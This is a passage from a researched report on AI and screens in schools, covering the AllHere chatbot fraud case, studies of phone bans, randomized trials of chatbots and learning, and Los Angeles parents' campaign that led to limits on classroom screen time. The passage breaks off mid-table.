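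The criminal case against AllHere's founder and chief executive, Joanna Smith-Griffin, concerns what she told investors. In November 2024, federal prosecutors in New York charged her with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. They allege in *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) that she told investors AllHere had earned about $3.7 million in 2020, when it had earned about $11,000, and that she falsely listed New York City's education department as a customer. They say she obtained nearly $10 million this way and spent some of it on a house and her wedding.

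Smith-Griffin pleaded not guilty in December 2024, according to *Woman Charged With AI Education Firm Fraud Spending on Wedding* (Lee, 2024). By April 2025 she was in talks with prosecutors to resolve the case, according to *USA v. Smith-Griffin*, a page on the proceedings from the legal news service Law360.

On February 25, 2026, the FBI searched Carvalho's home and his district headquarters office. According to Chalkbeat's *FBI raids Los Angeles Superintendent Alberto Carvalho’s home, offices* (2026), agents also searched a Florida house belonging to Debra Kerr, a former AllHere sales representative, and the affidavits explaining the searches are sealed. Two days later, the school board placed Carvalho on paid leave. He denied wrongdoing and asked for his job back, then resigned on June 21.

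Officials have not disclosed what the investigation is about. The link to the chatbot comes from unnamed law enforcement sources cited in *Carvalho Resigns as L.A. Unified Superintendent Amid Federal Investigation* (Blume, 2026), who said the investigation at least partly concerns Carvalho's dealings with a subcontractor on the AllHere project. When he resigned, prosecutors had charged neither him nor Kerr. The board still appeared to have confidence in him before the search, since its members had unanimously approved a new four-year contract for him in September 2025, well over a year after the chatbot failed.

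Carvalho left about ten weeks before the district blocked student AI, but the timing alone does not connect the two events.

### Phone bans as a model for parents

In June 2024, the month Ed went offline, the Los Angeles school board voted to ban students from using phones and social media during the school day. The ban took effect in February 2025. By August 2026, at least 39 states and Washington, D.C., had prohibited phones in public schools, according to Scientific American. Some of these laws apply only during lessons, while others also cover lunch and recess, which may be why other counts are lower. ParentMap's *The Push to Hit Pause on AI in Schools*, for example, gives a count of 23 states with bans during the school day.

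Fairplay, a national group that campaigns on children's use of technology, is now asking schools for a five-year pause on generative AI. Its campaign director, David Monahan, told ParentMap that the phone bans gave people the confidence to take on AI. "That really inspired people to say we can make a difference," he said. His account helps show how organizers think, but he speaks for a national campaign, not for parents in New York or local groups such as Schools Beyond Screens in Los Angeles.

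The precedent may also make parents look more powerful than they were, because many other people supported phone bans. The Pew Research Center found in spring 2026 that support had grown among American adults of every age group since 2024, and teachers had their own reasons to want phones out of class. Phones also belong to students' families, so a school can ban them without giving up anything it has bought, but pausing AI may require it to drop a reading program halfway through a contract.

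### What happened in schools that locked phones away

States passed most of these laws before there was much American evidence on what phone bans do. *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026), a large national study released in May 2026, examined middle and high schools that used pouches made by Yondr. Students put their phones in the pouches when they arrive. The pouches lock magnetically, and staff unlock them at the end of the day. Yondr gave the researchers records of 4,607 public schools that had bought pouches since 2014, and the main analysis covered schools that adopted them between 2023 and 2025.

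The schools chose the pouches themselves, so this was not a randomized trial. The researchers instead used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in schools that adopted pouches with the change over the same years in similar schools that did not. Suppose that suspensions rise from 5.0 to 6.3 per 100 students in the pouch schools, and from 5.0 to 5.5 in the others. Then:

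effect of the pouches = (6.3 − 5.0) − (5.5 − 5.0) = 0.8 suspensions per 100 students

The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the pouches. This can't be proved, but the researchers checked that the groups had followed similar trends beforehand. They also published their analysis plan in advance, which left them less room to select favorable results.

The pouches reduced phone use. Teachers in schools that adopted them reported that the share of students using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61 percent to 13 percent. Location signals from phones on school grounds fell by about 30 percent by the third year. That figure understates the drop among students because it includes the phones of teachers and other adults.

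In the year a school adopted pouches, its suspension rate rose by roughly 16 percent, but the increase faded in later years. Students may have behaved worse without their phones, or schools may have punished them for breaking the new rule. Students' ratings of their own well-being also fell in the first year, by about 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 42nd. By the second year after adoption, the effect on well-being was positive, at 0.16 standard deviations.

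Test scores hardly changed. Across all schools, Allcott and colleagues could rule out an average gain of more than 0.008 standard deviations over the first three years, which is less than a third of a percentile point for a student in the middle. High school scores rose by about 0.024 standard deviations, mostly in math, and middle school scores fell by about half that much. Attendance, online bullying and students' ratings of their own attention in class did not improve, although the researchers are less sure of the attention result because the schools in that part of the data were already following different trends.

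The study measures the benefit of a strict phone rule over a mild one. Most of the schools that bought pouches already had some restriction, such as telling students to keep phones out of sight, and so did many of the comparison schools. The figures therefore do not show what would happen if a school with no phone rules banned phones completely.

Findings on other bans are mixed. Allcott and colleagues cite a study in England that found higher scores, particularly among weaker students, and one in Sweden that found no academic effect. Figlio and Ozek studied a large Florida district that required students to keep their phones silenced and out of sight. They found that disciplinary incidents rose at first and that test scores rose by about 0.6 percentile points in the second year.

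The Yondr results offer some support, after the first year, to advocates who promised calmer, happier students, but very little to those who promised higher test scores. One possible reason for the weak test-score results is that students without phones still have laptops. Allcott and colleagues suggest that students could turn to videos and social media on those laptops, but they tracked phones and did not measure what students did on school computers.

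## 2025 to summer 2026: experiments on chatbots and learning

New York first blocked ChatGPT partly on the prediction that it would not build students' critical thinking. Researchers began testing such predictions in 2023, and by summer 2026 they had run dozens of experiments on students using generative AI. The most informative experiments take the AI away before the test. Their results differ, apparently in part because students have the chatbot do different things.

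The main worry is cognitive offloading, which means using a tool to do the mental work that a task would otherwise require. Writing a shopping list is a common and usually harmless example. In school, though, the mental work is often the purpose of the task. A teacher assigns twenty equations so that students practice solving them. Even Microsoft, which sells AI to schools, warns in its evidence review *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) that students who depend too much on chatbots can form weaker memories, and that using ChatGPT without guidance can harm critical thinking.

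### A Turkish high school with and without GPT-4

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) describe the best-known experiment on chatbots in schools in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2025. They ran it in fall 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11, in about 50 classes at a large high school in Turkey, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The students practiced math in four 90-minute sessions covering about 15 percent of the curriculum.

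Classes were randomly assigned to one of three groups. The first practiced without AI. The second used "GPT Base," which looked and behaved like ordinary ChatGPT and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 model, so students could ask it for the answer. The third used "GPT Tutor," which ran on the same model but was instructed to give hints designed by teachers and to withhold the answer. After practicing, all the students took an exam without AI.

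During practice, students with GPT Base earned grades 48 percent higher than students without AI, and students with GPT Tutor earned grades 127 percent higher. On the exam, the GPT Base students scored 17 percent lower than the students who had practiced without AI, and the GPT Tutor students scored about the same as that group.

A 17 percent drop is smaller than it may sound, because it is a share of a low score. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, compared results across trials and put this one at 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The standard deviation among students without AI was 27.7 points out of 100. Then:

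gap on the exam = 0.19 × 27.7 ≈ 5.3 points

average without AI = 5.3 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 31 points

The students without AI therefore averaged about 31 on the exam, and the GPT Base students about 26. To compare this with practice, suppose that the students without AI scored 30 on the practice problems. The reported gains would then produce these averages:

| Group | Practice, with AI where available | Exam, without AI |
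|---|---|---|
| No AI | 30 | 31 |
| GPT Base | 44 | 26 |
| GPT Tutor | 68 | 31 |

Students who used either chatbot scored higher during practice, but the GPT Base students learned less than students who practiced without a chatbot, and the GPT Tutor students learned no more. Bastani and colleagues suggest that students used GPT-4 as a "crutch" during practice. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where several of the researchers work, reports that students who used AI, even the high achievers, overestimated how much they had learned.

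Giving hints and withholding answers removed nearly all of the harm, so the experiment is weak evidence against AI tutors in general. It is also weak evidence for buying one, because the 127 percent gain was in practice scores.

The experiment took place at one school over one semester, with a model that OpenAI released in March 2023. The youngest students were ninth graders, one grade above the oldest students under New York's moratorium. The result is more relevant to New York's high schools, where the program in the math pilot, Edia, is more like GPT Tutor than GPT Base.

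### Essays, memory and brain activity

A study from the MIT Media Lab attracted more attention, though its evidence was much weaker. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues asked adults to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. As they wrote, the researchers recorded their brains' electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, a technique called electroencephalography (EEG). EEG can show how closely activity in one part of the brain tracks activity in another. These links were weakest in the people using ChatGPT and strongest in those working without tools.

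The study's 55 participants were all undergraduates, postgraduates or university staff, according to a Stanford evidence review that Walker, Fesler and colleagues published in November 2026. In the ChatGPT group, 83 percent could not quote a line from their own essay when asked, compared with 11 percent in each of the other groups. Each group had about 18 people, so these percentages correspond to 15 people in the ChatGPT group and 2 in each of the others.

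Weaker links during a task show that the brain was working differently at that moment, but they can't show lasting harm. One would expect roughly this when software does some of the writing, and a calculator might well have a similar effect on someone doing long division. The memory result is striking despite the small groups, but people who let ChatGPT draft their sentences would naturally find them hard to quote, and quoting an essay doesn't test whether its author understands the subject. The study also included no children. A nine-year-old may not yet know how to write an essay, so handing one over to ChatGPT could do more harm than it would to an adult who does, but Kosmyna and colleagues did not test this.

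A study of 85 business undergraduates in Brazil, which Walker and colleagues also review, measured memory over a longer period. Students prepared a presentation on AI with either ChatGPT or traditional materials, then took a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT users scored lower, but they had spent 3.2 hours preparing, compared with 5.8 hours for the others, so studying less may explain some of the gap.

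### Math homework since ChatGPT

Experiments last for hours or weeks, but *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses ten years of records from ALEKS, an online math program, to look for the effects of AI. Four of the paper's five authors work for McGraw Hill, which publishes ALEKS. The paper compares word problems, which a student can copy into a chatbot and answer within seconds by pasting back the result, with problems that require the student to read a graph and move points on the screen, which are much harder to hand over to a chatbot.

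If students were using chatbots for homework, they should have spent less time on word problems after November 2022, but not on graph problems. Over the next eleven quarters, time on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 31.3 percent in high school, 26.9 percent in college and 9.0 percent in middle school. The estimated fall in fifth grade was 1.3 percent, which is indistinguishable from no change.

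Students may have worked faster for innocent reasons, such as better teaching of word problems. To check, the researchers used a placement test that ALEKS runs for more than 400 colleges, which some students take under supervision and others take alone. Those who took it alone sped up on word problems after ChatGPT appeared, while those under supervision did not.

The same test gave the researchers a measure of learning. Under supervision, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so a 25 percent fall in the odds is not a 25 percent fall in the score. Suppose students used to get 60 percent of word problems right. Then:

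old odds = 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5

new odds = 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125

new share correct = 1.125 ÷ (1 + 1.125) ≈ 53 percent

The estimate is based on 6,698 answers and is imprecise. The true fall in the odds could be anywhere from 2 to 44 percent. Among students who took the test alone, the odds of a right answer rose by 85 percent. It is hard to see how a change in curriculum could make students worse at word problems when supervised but better at them when unsupervised.

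Rismanchian and colleagues did not observe students using chatbots, so the role of AI is an inference, though a persuasive one. They measured learning only in students entering college. For grades 5 to 8, they found little or no change in study time and did not measure what students remembered. The finding also concerns unsupervised work. Neither district's policy has much effect on a seventh grader who photographs a worksheet at home and gives it to ChatGPT on a phone.

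### Trials that found gains

De Simone and colleagues (2025) evaluated a World Bank program in Nigeria in which secondary students practiced English after school for six weeks with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. Teachers guided the sessions. Among 759 students, those in the program scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on an English test taken without AI, and 0.21 higher on their school's regular end-of-term exam, according to Contractor and Reyes. The second result is more impressive because the exam was part of ordinary schooling. However, students in the program got extra English classes with both a teacher and a chatbot, and the trial can't show how much of the gain came from each. The same problem affects the after-school software programs that the Peru laptop researchers warned about.

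In a Harvard physics course, Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with active learning, in which students solve problems together in class. Active learning is a harder standard to beat than a lecture, but students learned more with the tutor, in less time. An article in the Star-Telegram cautions against expecting the same result elsewhere, because the students were already highly motivated and good at studying, and the professors who taught the course had built the tutor. Few sixth graders are that motivated and good at studying, and few have a tutor built by their own teachers.

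The favorable trial closest to the grades New York restricted took place in Sierra Leone. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, 2026) covered 1,763 students in grades 7 and 8, in 48 junior secondary math classes. In randomly chosen classes, teachers spent half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks using Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot that takes students through a topic in steps. Students worked in pairs toward goals set by the teacher and had a class discussion. Their math scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with classes that had standard lessons, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Students who were already stronger at math gained more. Google has an interest in the result, although its researchers published their plan in advance. Classrooms in Sierra Leone also differ from those in New York City,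 especially in what students would otherwise have done with the time.

Contractor and Reyes ran their own trial with 211 undergraduates, who had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half of the rooms allowed AI. All the students then took a test without it. Those who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher that day and 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) higher a week later. They used ordinary ChatGPT, with no special instructions to protect their learning, so the result is evidence against the claim that general-purpose chatbots always harm learning.

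Contractor and Reyes's review of other experiments supports this. It combined 14 randomized trials that compared students with and without AI and tested both groups without it. The average effect was a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.29. The Turkish trial had one of the worst results in the set, so it is not typical of research on chatbots. But nine of the 14 trials tested university students or medical trainees, and only two included any children under 14.

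### Asking for an explanation or asking for the answer

Contractor and Reyes propose that a chatbot has two opposite effects on learning, which may explain why GPT-4 harmed Turkish teenagers while ChatGPT helped American undergraduates. It can explain things, so students learn more from each minute of reading, but it can also write the essay, so they can hand in a good one without learning anything.

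They set this out in a simple mathematical model. A student divides effort between reading and writing, both of which build knowledge, and wants both to learn and to get a good grade. With the illustrative values that they use for their own graph, a student without AI puts 2 units of effort into reading and 3 into writing, and each unit of effort yields one unit of knowledge. Now suppose that a chatbot makes reading 50 percent more productive. Then:

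without AI: 2 + 3 = 5 units of knowledge

AI explains, student writes: (3 × 1.5) + 3 = 7.5 units

AI explains and writes: (1.5 × 1.5) + 1 = 3.25 units

In the second case, the student reads more because reading is now more productive. In the third, the grade no longer depends on what the student knows, so the student puts less effort into both reading and writing. With these values, a chatbot would have to double the productivity of reading just to bring the student who delegates back to 5. The numbers are invented, but the model explains how the same tool can help one student and hurt another.

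The chat logs from the trial fit the model. Of the students who used AI, 61 percent asked it to work with them, mainly by explaining things, 9 percent had it do the work, and 27 percent did both. The students who had AI do the work handed in essays rated 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI. A week later, when both groups wrote unaided, the students who had used AI this way scored slightly lower. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because students chose how to use the chatbot, and those who had it do the work may have cared less about the topic from the start.

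Other researchers have avoided that problem by choosing at random which use to steer each student toward. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four, including the Turkish trial, students learned more when the researchers pushed them to do more of the thinking. In the other two, it made no difference. One of the four, by Kreijkes and colleagues, involved 344 students in England, aged 14 and 15, who studied passages by using a chatbot running on GPT-3.5, taking notes, or doing both. Those who took notes, with or without the chatbot, remembered and understood more than those who used only the chatbot. Students still liked the chatbot better and thought it had helped them more.

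Withholding answers does not always help students learn. Walker and colleagues describe a 2026 trial by Cao and colleagues in which 199 American college students got feedback from GPT-5. Students who received the answer and an explanation immediately did better on the later test than those who had to work through encouragement and hints first. A stuck student may learn a lot from seeing a solution, provided the student has seriously tried the problem first.

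The Brookings Institution's Global Task Force on AI and Education makes a related distinction between "narrow" AI, which uses vetted content and forms part of good teaching, and "wide" AI, meaning extensive use of general-purpose chatbots. *3 reasons why ‘going slow to go fast’ is the right approach* (Brookings, 2026) reports that the task force found meaningful benefits in narrow AI and significant risks in wide AI. The task force's central educational concern is that students will use AI to bypass effortful thinking. The Turkish trial supports the distinction. The Contractor and Reyes trial fits it less well, because a general-purpose chatbot raised scores there. The American trials of narrow tutors also fit it less well, because the usual problem was that students ignored the tutors.

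### AI tutors that students barely used

Stanford's National Student Support Accelerator, a center that studies tutoring, reviewed the evidence on AI tutors in *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (August 2026). The review rates human tutoring as highly effective and the effectiveness of AI-only tutoring as unknown. It also reports that when students worked alone, 40 to 47 percent never used the AI platform, a figure commentators repeated when New York and Los Angeles announced their limits.

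That figure comes from *Access is Not Enough* (2026), for which Robinson, Gormley and colleagues ran two trials of an AI reading platform in elementary schools. One involved 174 students in grades 1 to 5 in an after-school program, and the other involved 181 students in grades 1 to 3 during the school day. Some students worked on the platform alone. Others worked alongside a program staff member or a middle school student, whose job was to keep them going, not to teach. The trials lasted 14 to 31 weeks, and the provider recommended 30 minutes a week.

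Among the students working alone, 39 percent in one district and 47 percent in the other never used the platform, although the schools had set aside time for it. Average use was 2.2 and 5.2 minutes a week, respectively. The Stanford brief attributes these averages to the students who logged on, but the study's results give them for everyone working alone. Dividing by the share who used the platform gives about 4 and 10 minutes a week for users, still far below 30.

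Adding a human helper added 1 to 4 minutes a week and did not improve reading scores. Both groups had access to the AI, so these trials show that a helper was not enough to make the platform work. They do not show whether the platform teaches children to read when they use it, or why so many students stayed away. Robinson told Chalkbeat that some students may have found the platform dull, and that other students' teachers may have given them something else to do, possibly something better (Meltzer, 2026, *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*).

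Older students at least tried their chatbot tutor in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), a study of 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years. The tutor was Khanmigo, a Khan Academy chatbot that answers math questions without giving away solutions. Oreopoulos and Low randomly assigned low-performing students to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during the school day. The comparison students used other digital math programs and had small-group lessons with a teacher, Chalkbeat reported.

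Ninety-six percent of the students tried Khanmigo at least once, but the median student messaged it on only about one practice day in three, and in just 17 percent of exercise sessions that included a mistake. Most of the messages were bare answers or clicks on a suggested prompt. The gains were similar to those from Khan Academy practice without AI. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, has emphasized a gain of 0.14 standard deviations among students with sustained exposure, according to EdWorkingPapers, which hosts the study. That figure covers the practice program and the chatbot together, so it can't show that the chatbot added anything.

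In a companion trial, *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) gave middle school students in the same Tennessee county a math practice program called NUMI, with an AI tutor for some and without one for others. Walker and colleagues put the sample at 6,997 students in grades 6 to 8, across 20 schools. The students with AI worked more slowly and tried fewer questions, but they got more of those questions right. On a test a week later, they had learned no more overall. The tutor did help on one of the items they had practiced, when students had to get three answers right in a row before moving on. This is the cleanest American test of a chatbot in the grades New York restricted, because the only difference between the groups was the AI. It covered only brief practice on one topic, so it is weak evidence about the effects of a year of use.

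Results in reading are more encouraging, but the evidence is weaker. Walker and colleagues include two studies of Coursemojo, an AI program that questions sixth graders about what they read and gives feedback on their writing. Students who used it scored about 8 points higher on Tennessee's state reading test and 10.5 points higher on Texas's. The second study found no significant difference on another reading test. Neither study assigned the program randomly, so the schools that used it may have differed in other ways.

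None of the 52 studies that Walker and colleagues accepted as strong causal evidence includes Amira, the reading tutor that New York officials named as an example of software their moratorium would affect. *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* describes one New Mexico family's experience with it. The mother said that when her daughter stumbled over the word "usually," Amira had her spend time defining a word she already understood. Her son refused to use Amira. In the same article, Susanna Loeb, who runs the Stanford tutoring center, said researchers' biggest finding about AI tutors is that "the take-up is very low." One family's experience can't replace a trial, and low use doesn't show how well Amira works for a child who keeps using it.

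AI has done better when it helps human tutors than when it replaces them. In a trial with 900 human tutors and 1,800 students, Tutor CoPilot, which suggests what a tutor might say next, raised the share of students who mastered a lesson by 4 percentage points, and by 9 points among students of lower-rated tutors. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM team at Google and Eedi, 2025) tested an AI that drafted messages to 165 British students aged 13 to 15, with human tutors approving or editing each one. The tutors accepted 76.4 percent of the drafts with almost no changes, and the students did at least as well as those who chatted only with human tutors.

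Both New York and Los Angeles still let teachers use AI, and the evidence on teachers' use is also mixed. Walker and colleagues report a trial in Türkiye in which 193 teachers of grades 5 to 12 got a chatbot for planning lessons and other tasks. Average exam scores did not change, but students became less motivated, and scores fell among the students of weaker teachers. The teachers mostly used the chatbot to produce materials and made few edits, so they may have been offloading work too.

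### Which models and which ages

Most of these experiments tested old models. Kreijkes and colleagues used GPT-3.5, from 2022. The Turkish, Nigerian and Harvard trials used GPT-4, from 2023, and the undergraduates in the Contractor and Reyes trial had GPT-4o, from 2024. Of the studies described here, only Cao and colleagues' tested GPT-5. Newer models make fewer mistakes in math and explain more clearly, which should make them better tutors, but they are also better at doing a student's homework. In *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis of studies with college students, learning did not differ significantly between early versions of ChatGPT, but this may not hold for later ones.

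The lack of research on younger children is a more serious gap. Stanford's SCALE Initiative found 20 strong causal studies for *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, published in March 2026, but none tested American schoolchildren using AI. By the end of June, five studies had done so. Walker and colleagues now list 42 studies of students using AI, in any country and at any age. Only seven include anyone in eighth grade or below, and none includes a child younger than fifth grade. Three of the seven randomly assigned students to learn with or without AI. The NUMI trial found no overall gain, and the Sierra Leone trial found a fairly large gain. The British trial compared supervised AI with human tutors, so it does not show how the students would have done without a tutor.

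A few trials outside that list included younger children. Kazemitabaar and colleagues taught programming to 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 over ten sessions, some of them with OpenAI's Codex, an early model that writes code. According to Contractor and Reyes, the Codex users did far better during training, by 1.67 standard deviations, but no better on a test without it. Edtech Insiders' *Balancing the Equation* describes a trial with about 1,000 students in grades 3 to 9 in Ghana. It tested Rori, a math chatbot on WhatsApp that offers hints before it shows a solution. Henkel and colleagues, who ran the trial, reported a gain of 0.37 standard deviations after eight months, but the students used Rori in addition to their normal math lessons.

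The only trials here that included first or second graders are the two by Robinson and colleagues, and everyone in those had access to the AI. None of these experiments therefore compares learning with and without a chatbot for the youngest children under New York's moratorium, those from 2-K through second grade. Officials could reasonably wait because this evidence is missing, but its absence doesn't show that chatbots harm these children.

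| Study | Students | Tool | Duration | Result | Tested without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson and colleagues | Grades 1–5 | AI reading platform, with or without a human helper | 14–31 weeks | Helper did not raise reading scores; no group without AI | Yes |
| Henkel and colleagues | Grades 3–9, Ghana | Rori | 8 months | +0.37 | Yes |
| Kazemitabaar and colleagues | Ages 10–17 | Codex | 10 sessions | −0.05 (not significant) | Yes |
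| Oreopoulos and colleagues | Grades 6–8, US | AI tutor in NUMI | Short practice, test a week later | No overall gain | Yes |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Middle school, US | Khanmigo with Khan Academy | 2 school years | Similar to Khan Academy without AI | Yes |
| LearnLM team and Fab AI | Grades 7–8, Sierra Leone | Gemini Guided Learning | 8 weeks | +0.26 | Yes |
| Bastani and colleagues | Grades 9–11, Turkey | GPT-4, plain or with hints | Four 90-minute sessions | −0.19 plain; −0.01 with hints | Yes |
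| De Simone and colleagues | Secondary school, Nigeria | Microsoft Copilot (GPT-4) | 6 weeks | +0.24 | Yes |
| Kestin and colleagues | Harvard undergraduates | Custom tutor (GPT-4) | Single lessons | Better than active learning in class | Yes |
| Contractor and Reyes | US undergraduates | Mainly ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Up to 35 minutes | +0.28; +0.21 a week later | Yes |
| Kosmyna and colleagues | Adults at universities | ChatGPT | Short essay sessions | 83 percent could not quote their essay | Recall of own essay only |

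## Los Angeles parents campaign against school screens, 2025 to June 2026

Parents in Los Angeles campaigned against the tablets and laptops that the school district had handed out during the pandemic. Their group, Schools Beyond Screens, started in 2025 with fewer than a dozen parents, according to Axios' *Some San Diego parents are pushing schools to further limit screens* (2026). By the end of June 2026, the school board had voted to take devices away from its youngest students and limit screen time for other students. The parents' complaints included generative AI, but neither vote was about AI.

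### How the group formed and worked

Lila Byock founded Schools Beyond Screens after questioning her oldest son's school in central Los Angeles. The school had given the boy, then 11, an iPad and once penalized him for not having it in PE class. Byock told Carrillo that when she asked why so much of the teaching was digital, nobody argued that it was better. The school had the devices from the pandemic and saw no reason to stop using them.

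By April 2026 the group had about 2,000 members in the Los Angeles area, according to the Washington Examiner's *Los Angeles schools take the lead in issuing classroom screen time limits* (2026). That is roughly one for every 200 students in the district, so its influence can't have come from its size alone.

On its website, the group supports technology in schools that is "intentional, limited, transparent, and genuinely useful," according to EdCal's *LAUSD considers limiting student screen use by grade spans* (2026). It wants districts to block distractions, set independent standards for judging whether products work, and give parents, teachers and students a say in screen policy.

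The district's history helped the parents argue for independent standards. In 2013, it set out to give every student an iPad. Langreo and Prothero (2026), in *Nation’s 2nd Largest District Moves to Limit Student Screen Use*, describe the slow rollout, the poor uptake in classrooms and an FBI investigation of the contracts, which ended without charges against the district. The later failure of the chatbot "Ed" prompted the group to start a petition, Get Big Tech Off Kids' Desks, urging the district to audit recent technology contracts and make sure the products were "safe, legal and effective." More than 1,000 people signed, according to The Star's *In backlash against tech in schools, parents are winning rollbacks*, a reprinted New York Times article.

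Some parents organized at individual schools. Alisha Mernick, who teaches art education at California State University, Northridge, started a campaign at her son's elementary school to help families opt out of i-Ready, the math and reading program, and then presented it to other Los Angeles parents over Zoom. But Cori Cross, a pediatrician who advised the board on its resolution, said in Scientific American's *Should schools limit kids' screen time?* that families had been unable to opt their children out of digital teaching tools. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless some schools were more flexible than the district.

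Other members spoke at board meetings and listening sessions, posted on social media and met with administrators. The superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, called their concerns "newly informed privilege" and defended the devices as a matter of equity. The board put him on leave on February 27, 2026, after the FBI searches, and 11 days later it gave public notice of a resolution to limit screen time. His leave removed a powerful critic of the parents, though board members gave other reasons for acting.

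Nick Melvoin, who had sponsored the 2024 phone ban, introduced the resolution after working with the group, and he praised its members at the April meeting. Another board member, Tanya Ortiz Franklin, told the parents, "You've really been speaking to our hearts," according to KPBS's *Parents push San Diego Unified to limit classroom screen use* (2026). This is good evidence that the campaign mattered, but both members also had their own reasons. Melvoin had seen children as young as preschoolers using devices all day, and Ortiz Franklin said she had seen at home how distracting screens could be.

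### What the parents objected to

Only some of the parents' complaints concerned learning, and the most direct of these was distraction. Katie Pace, who has three children in district schools, told Seshadri (2026) that her eighth-grade daughter completed all her assignments on a Chromebook and spent hours of class time watching cat videos and makeup tutorials. Other parents described elementary students playing video games in class and blamed the distraction for falling grades.

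Parents also doubted that the software taught much. Sandra Martinez Roe, a children's book author on the group's leadership team, said companies were selling programs without rigorous proof of their value and called the children "our guinea pigs." Mernick objected that i-Ready's reward points and cute animations would stop her five-year-old from developing her own motivation to learn. Curriculum Associates, which makes i-Ready, replied that the rewards resemble those teachers already use in class. The higher test scores among regular i-Ready users don't settle this argument because they don't measure motivation.

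When her first-grade son started having toilet accidents, Kate Brody, the group's policy director, blamed them on his being too absorbed in a classroom iPad to notice that he had to go. Julie Edwards tried to hide her daughter's school Chromebook at home, but the school required time on i-Ready, and after finishing her math the girl would play Minecraft. Edwards eventually moved her to a charter school that doesn't use technology. These complaints are about health, behavior and parents' control over their own homes, and a district could fix them all without raising test scores.

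Parents also raised concerns about privacy and unsuitable content. Fourth graders had to use an AI app to make portraits of Pippi Longstocking, the fictional Swedish schoolgirl, and parents reported that it generated sexualized images. The district said it had reviewed how classes used the app and worked with the company on "strengthening content controls." Of all the parents' complaints, this one bears most directly on the later AI block, but it concerns safety rather than learning.

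Vincent Kirk, who teaches 11th-grade English at Belmont High School, stopped all use of screens in class after discovering that most of his students had relied on AI for their midterm papers. He told Seshadri that there was panic in the first months, and that his students had to relearn how to write on lined paper. Then, he said, their writing grew deeper and more of them joined discussions. Kirk had no comparison class, so it is impossible to say how much they would have improved without the change.

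The district said students used screens less than the parents believed. It put average use during the school day at 31 to 50 minutes for elementary students and 86 to 128 minutes for older ones. Melvoin didn't question the district's sincerity, but as he understood it, the district could not track a student's total time across every program and device. Even an accurate average would not address Pace's concern, since a few students could be watching videos for hours while most of their classmates used screens very little.

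### The April resolution

The board passed *Using Technology with Intention: Establishing Guidelines for Student Screen Time* on April 21, 2026. LAUSD's index of the meeting lists Melvoin, Ortiz Franklin, Karla Griego and the student member, Jerry Yang, as its authors. *Los Angeles schools set limits on classroom screen time* (Trotta, 2026) gives the vote as 6–0 with one recusal. Some reports call it unanimous, which is also accurate because every member who voted was in favor. The board president, Scott Schmerelson, recused himself, as he did again in June, because he owns stock in Google, which owns YouTube.

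The resolution left the limits for older students to staff, who had until June to write a policy with daily and weekly maximums for each grade. It offered one hour a day for grades 3 to 5 only as an example. Staff also had to eliminate student devices from early education through first grade and stop students from choosing their own videos on YouTube and other streaming services. Elementary and middle school students would have to put devices away at lunch, at recess and between classes. For grades 2 to 5, the board encouraged schools to replace one-to-one devices with shared laptop carts or computer labs.

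Reports differ on which grades would lose devices altogether. Carrillo describes a focus on eliminating screen time for "elementary-age students," which would include children up to fifth grade. LAUSD's announcement, *L.A. Unified Board Approves Board Member Nick Melvoin’s Resolution*, refers only to the "youngest learners," and the policy that followed set the cutoff after first grade.

The board also ordered a public report on all classroom technology contracts, with separate figures for purchases by the central office and by schools. The teachers' union puts the contracts at $1.6 billion, according to Fortune (2026), which calls the report an audit. The report can show what the district bought and paid, but the petition had also asked whether the products were effective. Kelly Gonez, a board member, partly addressed this with an amendment requiring an assessment of i-Ready. EdSource reports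 that audience members cheered when board members mentioned it.

One parent thanked the board, then called the measure a "baby-step resolution" with "no teeth." Board member Sherlett Hendy Newbill voted for it but worried that staff had too little time to write a good policy by June.

### The limits approved in June

Staff presented a draft on May 19 that set firm limits for grades 2 to 5 but only recommended limits for older students, of two hours a day in middle school and three in high school. They also collected feedback from nearly 19,000 people, who mentioned students' focus and attention most often, followed by mental health, online safety and privacy. On June 23 the board approved a stricter version. At that meeting, Melvoin won an amendment that lowered the limits for several grades and, from sixth grade up, divided them by subject so that teachers would not have to coordinate.

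The table gives the limits reported by Dale and Yu (2026). Its last column adds the district's averages for use in school and for use of district devices at home. The district publishes these averages only for elementary and secondary students as a whole.

| Grades | Limit, including homework | Starts | Average daily use before the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preschool to 1st | None allowed | August 2026 | 40–65 minutes (elementary) |
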